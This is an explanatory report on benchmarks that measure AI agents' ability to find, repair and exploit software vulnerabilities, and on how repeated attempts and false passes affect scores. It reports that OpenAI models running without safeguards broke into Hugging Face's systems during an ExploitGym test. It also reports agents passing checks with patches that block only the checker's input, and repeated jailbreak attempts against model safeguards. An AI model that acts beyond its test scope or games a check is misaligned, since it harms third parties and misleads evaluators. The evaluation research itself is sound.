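The lower score may not be fairer. At Level 1 the agent sees the description but not the reference crash, so an input that triggers a different flaw matching the description is a reasonable answer. Ding and Wu recommend that benchmark designers specify whether an answer must trigger one specific flaw or can trigger any flaw that fits the description.

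The audit's figures are approximate. In a blind review of 90 tasks on which the two model assessments agreed, human reviewers changed two labels, both false alarms. Nobody has independently checked the verdicts on which flaw each input triggered. The pass rates in the table come from a single run, and the groups of tasks may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to their materials.

Passes for the wrong flaw are likely to accumulate as the number of attempts grows, as false passes do in programming. Ding and Wu made one attempt per task, so their results do not show how quickly this happens.

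### Adding discovery and repair

CyberGym-E2E, by a team that includes several of CyberGym's developers, removes the vulnerability description. The agent gets the source code and the tools to build the program, and has to find a vulnerability, produce an input that triggers it and then repair the code. The benchmark has 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects, again mostly from OSS-Fuzz and ARVO.

The check has three required stages. The agent's input must crash the original program, the agent's repair must stop that crash, and the repaired program must still pass tests written by the project's developers. The before-and-after comparison therefore uses the agent's repair instead of the developers' repair. A fourth stage tests whether the agent's repair also stops the reference crash. Shi and colleagues use it only to determine whether the agent repaired the original vulnerability or another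 one, and they count both as successes.

In a separate, easier test, the agent receives the crashing input and the crash report and only has to repair the flaw. The following results for newer models are from runs with a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per task, except in the last row, which has no cost limit:

| Model | Repair only | Finds a crash | Completes all three stages | Also stops the reference crash |
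|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Finding a crash is the main obstacle. When GPT-5.4 found one, it completed the remaining stages 97% of the time. The score would be much lower if only the reference vulnerability counted (last column), because about a third of GPT-5.4's successes also stopped the reference crash. The agents had no vulnerability description to follow, so stopping a different crash is not a failure. But it does mean that success rates on CyberGym and CyberGym-E2E measure different things.

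The cost limit also has a large effect on scores. Without it, Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the score GPT-5.4 reached at $10. Claude's tokens cost much more than GPT-5.4's, so a ranking at a fixed dollar limit reflects prices as well as skill.

Shi and colleagues tested several budgets on an earlier set of 615 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed all three stages on 2.0% of tasks with $1, 10.4% with $5 and 10.6% with $10. Claude Opus 4.5 completed them on 0.4%, 11.0% and 19.2% at the same budgets, and on 34.1% with no cost limit. Shi and colleagues describe the overall pattern as diminishing returns, which fits Claude Sonnet 4.5, since it had almost stopped improving by $5, but fits Claude Opus 4.5 less well. With no cost limit, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.3 percentage points when its time rose from 30 to 60 minutes and another 10.9 when it rose to 90.

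Shi and colleagues observed that agents retrying a failed task tended to repeat their mistakes and usually failed again, so a second attempt may add little by itself. When the second attempt began with a summary of the first and an explanation of why it had failed, Claude Opus 4.5's overall success rate rose from 34.1% to 41.2%. The 41.2% is not a pass@2 score, because the second attempt was not independent of the first.

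A repair can also pass its check by blocking the one input that the checker uses, while leaving the underlying mistake in place. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of repairs did this and still counted as successes. The problem may be worse on difficult vulnerabilities. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found that, on six complex, high-impact vulnerabilities, two leading models rarely produced a complete repair that left the program's other behaviour unchanged. Some of the repairs passed the tests without addressing the cause. To make it harder for such repairs to pass, Vals AI also compares the agent's repaired program with the developers' version on hidden inputs.

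### Flaws outside the reach of a crash check

CyberGym and CyberGym-E2E cover memory errors in C and C++ because sanitizers can detect them reliably. Wang and colleagues cite reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla in which these errors make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities. But all three companies produce large programs with a lot of C and C++ code, so the share may be much lower in other kinds of software.

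Many serious flaws never cause a crash. For example, a website that doesn't check who is requesting an invoice may show one customer another customer's invoice. The program runs normally and uses its memory correctly, so a sanitizer reports nothing. Shi and colleagues' list of flaws that need a different check includes logic errors, injection flaws (in which a program treats a user's text as a command), web security problems and timing errors between parallel processes.

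Using OSS-Fuzz as a source narrows the range further. Automated testing triggered every vulnerability from it, usually in a program that reads structured input such as an image file. High scores on these tasks are therefore weak evidence about performance on flaws that fuzzers tend to miss.

A crash doesn't show that a vulnerability can be exploited, because some memory errors only make a program stop, while others can let an attacker take control of it. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* treats finding a vulnerability, reproducing it and exploiting it as three separate levels, and a crash check covers only the first two.

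## Checking that an exploit works

A check on an exploit has to confirm that the forbidden effect itself occurred. By the spring of 2026, the existing tests had become too easy. Anthropic reported that no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough to measure its Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were hard to tell apart on benchmarks where both scored near the maximum. In May, two research teams published harder benchmarks, ExploitGym and ExploitBench.

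### A secret outside the agent's reach

To test for a forbidden effect, an evaluator can put a secret where the agent has no permission to read it, then ask the agent for it. The evaluator generates a new random secret for each run, so neither a published solution nor the model's training data can contain it. The evaluator also keeps the secret in a different container from the agent's tools and removes every legitimate way to read it. An agent that submits the right value has almost certainly broken through the protection.

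Another option is to watch for the exploit's effect. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Sean Heelan had a separate program wait for a network connection that the target software cannot open in normal use, so a connection showed that the exploit had worked.

Neither check requires the evaluator to predict how the exploit will work. But a check on the effect alone does not show which vulnerability the agent used.

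### ExploitGym's tasks and validation

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) assembled 898 real vulnerabilities for *ExploitGym*. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 are in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 are in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Many of the 520 come from CyberGym, which Wang also helped develop.

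The agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the vulnerability and an input that triggers it, but not the developers' fix. It has to turn that input into an exploit that runs code with privileges it should not have. A secret flag, readable only with those privileges, shows whether the exploit worked. The agent attacks a separate copy of the program and can reset it to a clean state at any time.

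The researchers rebuilt the ordinary programs without sanitizers, which would have blocked any exploit. They also removed easy ways to get the flag, such as functions in the V8 test program that let any script read files.

To succeed in ExploitGym, an agent must capture the flag and exploit the vulnerability named in the task. Two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, examine the agent's log and exploit to decide whether it used that vulnerability, and human reviewers settle disagreements. To test the judges, two of the researchers labelled 58 successful runs by hand. The GPT-5.5 judge matched all 58 labels and the Claude judge matched 56. Both of the Claude judge's errors gave credit for exploiting an unrelated flaw. Only the Claude judge scored the runs of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, so those two models' success counts may be slightly too high.

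### Results with and without defences

Each model had one attempt of up to two hours per task, with standard software defences switched off. OpenAI and Anthropic also turned off the filters that normally block such requests. The last column of the table shows how many successes remained when Wang and colleagues repeated each model's solved tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Successes with defences on |
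|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview succeeded on 17% of the tasks. The highest possible score is unknown, because many tasks have no reference exploit and some of the vulnerabilities may not be exploitable. Mythos Preview had instructions that the other models did not, which may account for some of its lead.

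Mythos Preview solved 21% of the ordinary programs and 21% of the V8 tasks, although Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder. The counts in the table also suggest that V8 is harder, but ExploitGym has almost three times as many ordinary programs as V8 tasks. The kernel was harder for both leading models. Mythos Preview solved 6% of the kernel tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 11%, while the other five models solved two kernel tasks between them.

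The defences include placing a program's code and data at random memory addresses and, in V8, a sandbox meant to contain the damage from a memory error. They stopped most but not all of the exploits. Part of the drop in successful exploits may be due to chance, since a model that solved a task once might fail on a second try even with the defences off.

With a two-hour limit, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%, so the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview again with a six-hour limit. Claude Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 successes within 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still gaining at the end. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the centre that led the project, reports that Mythos Preview rose from 127 successes at two hours to 204 at six. That is a 61% increase for three times the time, but 204 is only 30% more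 than the 157 successes in the original two-hour test, so the return on the extra four hours is quite uncertain.

### Unintended routes

The judges rejected 90 of GPT-5.5's 210 flags and 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 because the agent had reached the flag without using the vulnerability in the task. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the one in the task. Less often, it decided that the vulnerability was not exploitable and searched for a new one, in a few cases by fuzzing the program.

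Whether these runs are failures depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants to know how serious a particular flaw is needs the stricter count. An attacker doesn't care which flaw works, so the number of flags is arguably the better measure of the danger to the software as tested. However, the tests use old versions of programs, and a model's training data may include other flaws in them that developers have since repaired.

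An agent can also go outside the test. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models running without their usual safeguards broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while attempting ExploitGym in an internal test.

### ExploitBench's ladder of checks

A flag check gives the same result for an agent that nearly completed an exploit and one that never triggered the vulnerability. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) instead uses 16 checks in five tiers, applied to 41 V8 vulnerabilities reported in 2024 or later. Unlike in ExploitGym, the agent sees the developers' fix, and V8's usual defences stay on.

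| Tier | What the agent's script has to do | How the checker confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the code | Run the code that the developers repaired | A special version of V8 records which lines ran |
| Triggering the flaw | Cause a crash or memory error | The checker compares the vulnerable and repaired versions and looks for a sanitizer report |
| Control inside the sandbox | Read or change V8's memory in forbidden ways | The script must return or write random values that the checker has chosen |
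| Control outside the sandbox | Gain the same power over the rest of the program's memory | The checker uses random values again, in memory beyond the sandbox |
| Full exploitation | Redirect the program, then run code of the agent's choosing | The program must jump to a random address, then set a random label that no ordinary script can set |

These checks are deterministic, so the same script with the same random values always gets the same result. For the upper three tiers, the checker runs the checks three times with new random values, and a step counts only if the script passes every time. This defeats scripts that contain a memory address copied from an earlier run. In an audit of 615 runs, Lee and Brumley found 429 such scripts, and none earned credit. The checker also receives its results through a separate channel, so a script can't pass by printing the expected answer.

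Lee and Brumley prefer this method to AI judges, whose verdicts can vary. But they describe running the random-value checks only on the vulnerable version of V8, so the checks confirm that the agent gained a forbidden power but not which flaw it used. ExploitGym needs its judges to determine which flaw the agent used.

An agent can submit scripts as often as it likes and learns each time which steps it has passed. An attempt ends after 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one action. Lee and Brumley limited turns rather than cost or time because prices and server speeds differ between companies. They note that under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, the average number of model calls per task differed about eightfold between models. Much of that spread came from Claude Opus 4.7, which usually stopped after a few minutes. Calls per minute of running time differed less than threefold.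 A turn limit doesn't equalize inference compute either, because some models produce about three times as many tokens per turn as others.

The results below count a vulnerability if at least one of three attempts reached the tier. Costs are averages for a single attempt.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Control inside sandbox | Control outside sandbox | Ran its own code | Cost |
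|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |

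### What partial credit reveals

Eight of the nine models would have scored zero if only the final step counted, but they differed widely on the earlier steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside the sandbox on 16 vulnerabilities, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely even triggered one. The first column is the least informative, because the agent can learn from the repair where to look.

The ladder also shows that most models that gained control inside the sandbox could not get out of it. Lee and Brumley attribute this to limited reasoning rather than the turn limit, because the failed attempts ended with widely varying numbers of turns left. But an agent that gives up early might have got further by using its remaining turns. When Lee and Brumley added automatic reminders to continue and submit work, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 vulnerabilities instead of 13, but outside it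 on one instead of two. More persistence therefore seems to help with the middle steps, but it did not help the model get out of the sandbox.

The software around the model mattered less. With Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-5.5 exploited one vulnerability to run its own code, and each attempt cost about a fifth as much. In the original test, it had completed every step on that vulnerability except running its own code.

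A crash is an unreliable sign of progress. Flaws in the part of V8 that translates JavaScript into machine code rarely cause one, because they produce wrong instructions rather than an immediate memory error. In one successful run, Mythos Preview gained control inside the sandbox before it produced a crash that met the checker's conditions. A crash check like CyberGym's would have recorded no progress until that crash.

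Readers can easily mistake a partial-credit score for a rate of working exploits. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI ran ExploitBench on Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for their joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% entirely from earlier steps, without running its own code on any of the 41 vulnerabilities. The most capable models ran their own code on an average of 20 of the 41, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives their average score as 76.2%. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest model with downloadable weights, scored 24%.

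AISI and CAISI disabled the safeguards of the closed US models for these tests, but did not have to disable Kimi K3's, which did not stop it from attempting exploits. The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, where it again trailed the leading US models. They call the assessment preliminary, and ExploitBench was the only benchmark they used to estimate Kimi K3's overall cyber capability. Moonshot has since released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with deliberately reduced hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

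By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, so the benchmark can no longer separate the best models. The same model was less successful on real systems without planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it succeeded on 30% of the medium challenges, 39% of the hard ones, and none in the most difficult group.

Results on the same target also depend on the choice of tasks. With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 V8 vulnerabilities in ExploitBench (44%) but 17 of the 185 in ExploitGym (9%). ExploitBench gave the agent the patch, feedback on each step and three attempts. ExploitGym also includes many flaws found by automated testing, which tend to be less exploitable than the ones people report.

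### Heelan's experiment and the role of tokens

Heelan published the experiment in January 2026, before either benchmark existed. Heelan built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and gave them a vulnerability in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. One of Heelan's agents had found the vulnerability, so there was no public exploit to copy.

The six scenarios differed in the defences, the restrictions on the exploit and the effect it had to achieve. The agents produced over 40 distinct working exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Claude Opus 4.5 solved four. Heelan ran each agent ten times with a limit of 30 million tokens per run, which cost about $30 with Claude Opus 4.5. That limit was enough for every scenario except the hardest, and most took less than an hour. GPT-5.2 solved the hardest one in just over three hours with 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, but Heelan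 ran four agents in parallel, so the real cost was closer to $150.

Heelan concludes that parts of offensive security are becoming "industrialised", meaning that an organisation's results will depend on how many tokens it can use rather than how many hackers it employs. For a task to be industrialised, an agent must be able to search for a solution without human help, which requires a suitable environment, tools and a model capable enough to make progress as it uses more tokens. There must also be a fast, accurate and automatic way to check the solution. Exploit development meets both conditions.

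Exploit development also has the advantage that an agent can search on its own copy of the software and use only the finished exploit on the real target. An agent moving through someone else's network has to do some of its searching there, where one wrong action may alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan therefore thinks the experiment provides less information about that kind of work.

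The results fit the argument, because Heelan could keep finding solutions to harder scenarios by spending more tokens, and the money ran out before the models stopped making progress. But all the exploits started from one vulnerability in one program, so they are not 40 independent tests. QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is at least ten times less complex. Heelan acknowledges that success on it does not prove agents could do the same on those larger targets. The exploits also relied on known gaps in the defences rather than new ways to defeat them.

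ExploitGym and ExploitBench provide some of the missing evidence on larger targets. It supports Heelan's condition that tokens are the limiting factor only when the model is already good enough to use them. Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from ExploitGym's extra hours, while Mythos Preview kept finding exploits.

### Unreliable exploits and refusals

Some exploits work only part of the time. In ExploitGym, one captured flag is enough, and the agent can reset the target after each failure. ExploitBench is stricter, since a script must pass three rounds in a row. Lee and Brumley accept that this rule gives too little credit to unreliable exploits.

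Requiring success in three independent rounds does not completely exclude unreliable exploits. An exploit that works half the time has a 12.5% chance of passing all three rounds, and a 74% chance of doing so at least once if the agent submits it ten times. A stricter evaluator could require the final script to pass more rounds after the agent has finished.

Reliability matters more when an attacker cannot try again. A failed exploit may crash the program and alert its owner. ExploitBench also does not test whether an exploit works on slightly different versions of V8, and an attacker may not know in advance which version the target runs.

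The agents are also inconsistent. On the 18 vulnerabilities where Mythos Preview ran its own code, it typically did so in two of three attempts, so its pass@1 would be lower than 18 of 41.

A success rate counts refusals as failures. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23, even though the researchers had special access. These refusals had little effect on the scores; excluding them would raise GPT-5.4's success rate only from 6.0% to 6.3%. Giving up early was probably a bigger problem. Claude Opus 4.7 often decided that a vulnerability was not exploitable and stopped. It averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for the older Claude Opus 4.6, and had fewer than half as many successes.

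Safeguards outside the model can have a much larger effect. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 was blocked before its first action in 88.2% of cases and made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. Without the filters, it produced 120 working exploits, so testing only the filtered version would have measured the filters and revealed almost nothing about the model's own ability.

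## Many independent attempts at the same task

An agent that fails a task once may solve it on the second or the fiftieth try. The gain from repeating a test depends mainly on how many tasks the agent solves only occasionally. Some of the extra successes may not be real if the checker accepts wrong solutions.

### Coverage curves in mathematics and programming

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in several mathematics and programming benchmarks. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, which equals pass@k averaged over the benchmark.

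One benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, has models fix real problems in open-source software and checks the results with each project's own tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Some weaker models improved even more in relative terms. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on a set of competitive programming problems with 10,000 attempts. But repetition does little for a model that has almost no chance of succeeding on any single attempt. The Pythia models, an older family, solved none of the same programming problems in 10,000 attempts each.

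Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula describes most of these curves:

coverage ≈ exp(a·k^(−b))

Here k is the number of attempts, a is negative and b is positive. The values of a and b differ between models and benchmarks. As k grows, k^(−b) shrinks towards zero and coverage approaches 100%. For SWE-bench Lite, a curve through the first and last points has a = −1.84 and b = 0.21. It predicts 27% coverage with five attempts, close to the 29.6% that Brown and colleagues measured.

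Because b is so small, the share of problems solved rises slowly with more attempts. If the same curve continued beyond 250 attempts, DeepSeek's model would need several hundred thousand attempts to solve 90% of the problems. That figure is only an illustration, because the formula is less exact than the scaling laws for training, and some of the measured curves do not follow it closely.

Within a family of models, the curves had similar shapes. A weaker model therefore needed a roughly constant multiple of a stronger model's attempts to improve by the same amount.

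### Why the average rises slowly

The slow rise is surprising at first, because the chance that every attempt at a task fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. At p = 5%, this chance is 60% after 10 attempts and 0.6% after 100.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace the difference to the mix of tasks. Imagine a benchmark with four equally large groups of tasks, each ten times harder than the one before. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds:

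| Success rate of one attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| Average | 13.9% | 36.4% | 60.9% | 84.7% |

Every group goes from rarely solved to almost always solved within about two columns. But the groups make this change one after another, so each tenfold increase in attempts raises the average by a similar amount, 22 to 25 percentage points.

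Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, for large k, a benchmark follows the formula if the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. Under mild assumptions, it follows the formula only if this condition is met. When b is less than 1, the density grows as p gets smaller. A smaller b means more tasks with very low success rates and a curve that improves more slowly as k increases.

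On each of 128 mathematics problems, the failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts, while the average over all problems followed the slower formula, consistent with the explanation. The same pattern appeared in data on repeated attempts to get past the safeguards of AI models, except for Llama 3 8B. Its safeguards failed on all 159 test requests within the permitted number of attempts. It had no group of very hard cases, and the average success rate against it rose faster than the formula predicts.

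The hardest tasks therefore determine how a curve continues, and a few attempts reveal little about them. An agent with a 26% success rate on a task will fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. If an agent fails a task in all ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from zero to about one in four.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose estimating the distribution of success rates, including those too low to measure directly, and calculating the curve from it. On artificial data where the true value of b was known, this method's error in b was about a tenth of the error from fitting the average curve. However, the formula implies that coverage eventually reaches 100%. If a model can never solve some of the tasks, its curve will level off below that, and extrapolating from a few attempts won't show where.

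### Repeated attempts at capture-the-flag tasks

Wei and colleagues ran one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, repeatedly on cyber tasks from InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. As the number of attempts rose from 1 to 10, the success rate increased significantly, but each further attempt added less than the one before.

They also tried longer attempts and several ways of revising the agent's instructions, its workflow or the model itself. They compared the methods on 36 InterCode-CTF tasks with a fixed amount of compute, 8 hours on one H100 chip, which cost less than $36. The unmodified agent had a single-attempt success rate of 0.58. The best method raised this by more than 40%, to at least 0.81.

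The 40% gain is relative and corresponds to about eight more tasks out of 36. The most effective method achieved it, and repeated attempts alone gained less. Part of the gain reflects extra chances rather than a more skilled agent, because it compares a score for one attempt with a score for several. The study counts every recovered flag as a success, although many flags on InterCode-CTF are recovered without an observed exploit. Even so, the result supports the main argument of Wei and colleagues that a single-attempt score understates what someone could achieve with the same model and very little money.

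In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better model also gains more from repeated attempts. They gave Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters up to five attempts per task, before and after training them on simulated records of CTF attempts. The trained models did better at every number of attempts. On NYU CTF Bench, a second attempt raised the success rate of the trained 14-billion-parameter model from 7.7% to 9.6%, and that of the untrained one from 2.0% to 3.0%.

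The trained model gained more in percentage points, but the untrained model gained more in relative terms. Both gained less than they would have if all tasks had been equally hard for them. In that case, a second attempt would have raised the trained model's score to 14.8%. The published figures imply that when the trained model solved a task once, it had about a 75% chance of solving it again, so most of the second attempt's successes were on tasks the first had already solved.

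A model that always picks the most probable next token would do much the same thing on every attempt, so researchers add some randomness. This can make each attempt less likely to succeed. In a separate test without randomness, the trained model solved 9.9% of the NYU tasks with one attempt, slightly more than it solved with two attempts with randomness. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that the second attempt may only have made up for the harm done by the randomness.

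Zhuo and colleagues observed that the gains shrank as the number of attempts approached five, and took this to mean that the first few attempts already find most of the useful approaches. Five attempts are too few to support that conclusion. In the table above, the first nine extra attempts add about 22 points and the next 90 add about 25, so the curve looks flat long before the gains end. Wei and colleagues also found diminishing returns over ten attempts, but neither study ran enough attempts to show whether the slow climb in *Large Language Monkeys* also occurs in CTFs.

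The number of attempts can change which model scores higher. Wei and colleagues gave their model different amounts of extra training. On the practice tasks, the version with the most training scored highest with a single attempt but fell behind with many. They attribute this to a loss of variety, since an agent that has settled on one approach tends to fail in the same way each time.

### Targets that allow one chance

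Wei and colleagues use pass@k for targets that an attacker can reset and the single-attempt rate for targets that retain the effects of earlier actions. A target with several identical copies counts as resettable, because an attacker can start fresh on each copy.

An attacker can use compute to retry an attack on a resettable target, but if the target allows only one chance, most of the improvement has to happen beforehand, on practice tasks. Wei and colleagues found that such preparation takes much more compute, so a small amount of compute mainly increases the risk to resettable targets. They recommend assessing the two kinds of target separately.

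The study provides only indirect evidence about one-chance targets, because all its tasks were CTFs that an evaluator can restart. A single attempt at such a task may include many failed commands, none of which alerts anyone or ends the attempt. A single attempt would probably succeed less often on a real system that reacts to mistakes.

### The number of attempts in system cards

When AI developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and risks. These cards have used very different values of k. Wei and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini used pass@12, calculated from 16 attempts, and that Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet used k = 30. In a joint report on OpenAI's o1, AISI and its US counterpart used k = 10.

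These choices have a large effect on scores. A task that a model solves in 5% of attempts has a 5% chance of counting as solved under pass@1, 40% under pass@10, 46% under pass@12 and 79% under pass@30. A developer could therefore report large gains by raising k without changing the model.

Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators increase the number of attempts until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped. This is sound advice when the score levels off. If the benchmark contains many very hard tasks, the score may keep rising slowly for thousands of attempts, and the evaluator will have to stop at an arbitrary point. Publishing scores for several numbers of attempts (k) would then be more informative than publishing a single score.

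Reporting the success rate after several attempts as well as after one helps show whether a model keeps failing the same tasks. On SRE-Bench, which tests working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. Three more attempts removed nearly all of the newer model's failures but less than a third of the older model's. If the older model had been equally likely to solve every task, four attempts would have brought it to 96%, so most of its failures must have been on tasks that it rarely or never solves.

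More recent cards tend to report average success per attempt. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives a pass@1 of 100% on 35 of the 40 Cybench challenges, with ten attempts at each. The three older models in the same chart had 30 attempts per challenge. The extra attempts only make the estimate of the single-attempt success rate more precise, so 10 and 30 are not values of k in pass@k.

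AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.6 as reaching about 100% with 30 tries, and Mythos Preview as doing so on the first. This difference is not clear evidence of progress, because Anthropic had found that its grader was marking some correct submissions as wrong, and in the corrected results Claude Opus 4.6 also has a pass@1 of 100%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports no CTF results. It also drops CyberGym because the benchmark is saturated, with scores too close to the maximum to separate the best models. For ExploitBench and a test on the Firefox browser, Anthropic made five attempts per item and reports averages or totals. Claude Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 245 of 250 Firefox attempts, compared with 221 for Claude Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5.

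In the Firefox test, the model makes five attempts to produce an exploit from each of 50 groups of crashes. These 250 attempts are less independent than the 50 starting points suggest. In an earlier round with Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that almost every successful attempt used the same two vulnerabilities, whichever group the model started from. The results were therefore closer to 250 attempts at one task than to five attempts at each of 50 tasks. They showed that the model could reliably exploit those two vulnerabilities, but provided much less evidence about how many others it could exploit.

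Anthropic repeated the test without the two vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models, and in all it used four different vulnerabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than before. After reading a few logs, Anthropic tentatively suggests that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two as promising and spent its attempts on them without success, then explored the rest once they were gone. More attempts help little if an agent makes the same unproductive choice each time.

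### What saturated benchmarks can still show

The success rate on OpenAI's capture-the-flag (CTF) tests rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, calls the public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless" in The Next Web's *AI’s hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026). RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* says only that CTFs may be approaching saturation, and calls for tests in which defenders respond to the attack.

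A benchmark on which the best models score 100% can still measure reliability, though not what those models gain from more attempts. Mythos Preview made 350 attempts at Cybench challenges without a failure, so its average failure rate on them is probably below 1%. A pass@30 of 100% would be much weaker evidence of reliability, because it requires only one success in 30 attempts at each challenge. For the same reason, a benchmark that is saturated at a high k may still distinguish models by their single-attempt success rates.

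Saturated benchmarks are also good for finding faulty tests. When a model can solve every task, any failure probably comes from a refusal, a broken task or a grading error.

Small models score far below the maximum on CTFs. The best model that Zhuo and colleagues trained scored 20.0% on Cybench with one attempt. An evaluator could therefore still use CTFs to study repeated attempts with small models, though the results might not apply to the strongest models.

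Even the strongest models saturate only some categories of challenge. On Irregular's short, single-skill challenges, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% in both network attack simulation and vulnerability research and exploitation. In evasion, which means avoiding detection, it had 52%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Evasion was the only category with much left to measure, which an overall average would hide.

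### How false passes limit the gain

False passes limit the gain from repetition. If 5% of an agent's attempts solve a task and 2% pass the check through a shortcut, two in seven accepted results are false no matter how many attempts the agent makes.

On a benchmark with both easy and hard tasks, the share of accepted results that are false rises with the number of attempts. Suppose an agent truly solves half of the tasks in 50% of attempts and the other half in 0.5%, and passes each task through a shortcut in 2% of attempts. After one attempt per task, about 7% of the accepted results are false. If the agent keeps trying until every task has an accepted result, the share is 42%. The agent passes the easy tasks within a few attempts, mostly by truly solving them, but four out of five accepted results on the hard tasks come from shortcuts.

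Stroebl and colleagues observed this pattern in programming. They generated 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a benchmark of short coding tasks, and checked them first with the original tests and then with a much more thorough set. The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and gradually for the Code Llama models. The researchers could not explain why the models differed.

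They also calculated how many attempts are worth making when a false pass does harm. If a false pass did four times as much harm as a correct solution did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even with free compute. With enough harm per false pass, it was best to make no attempts. These experiments cover only programming.

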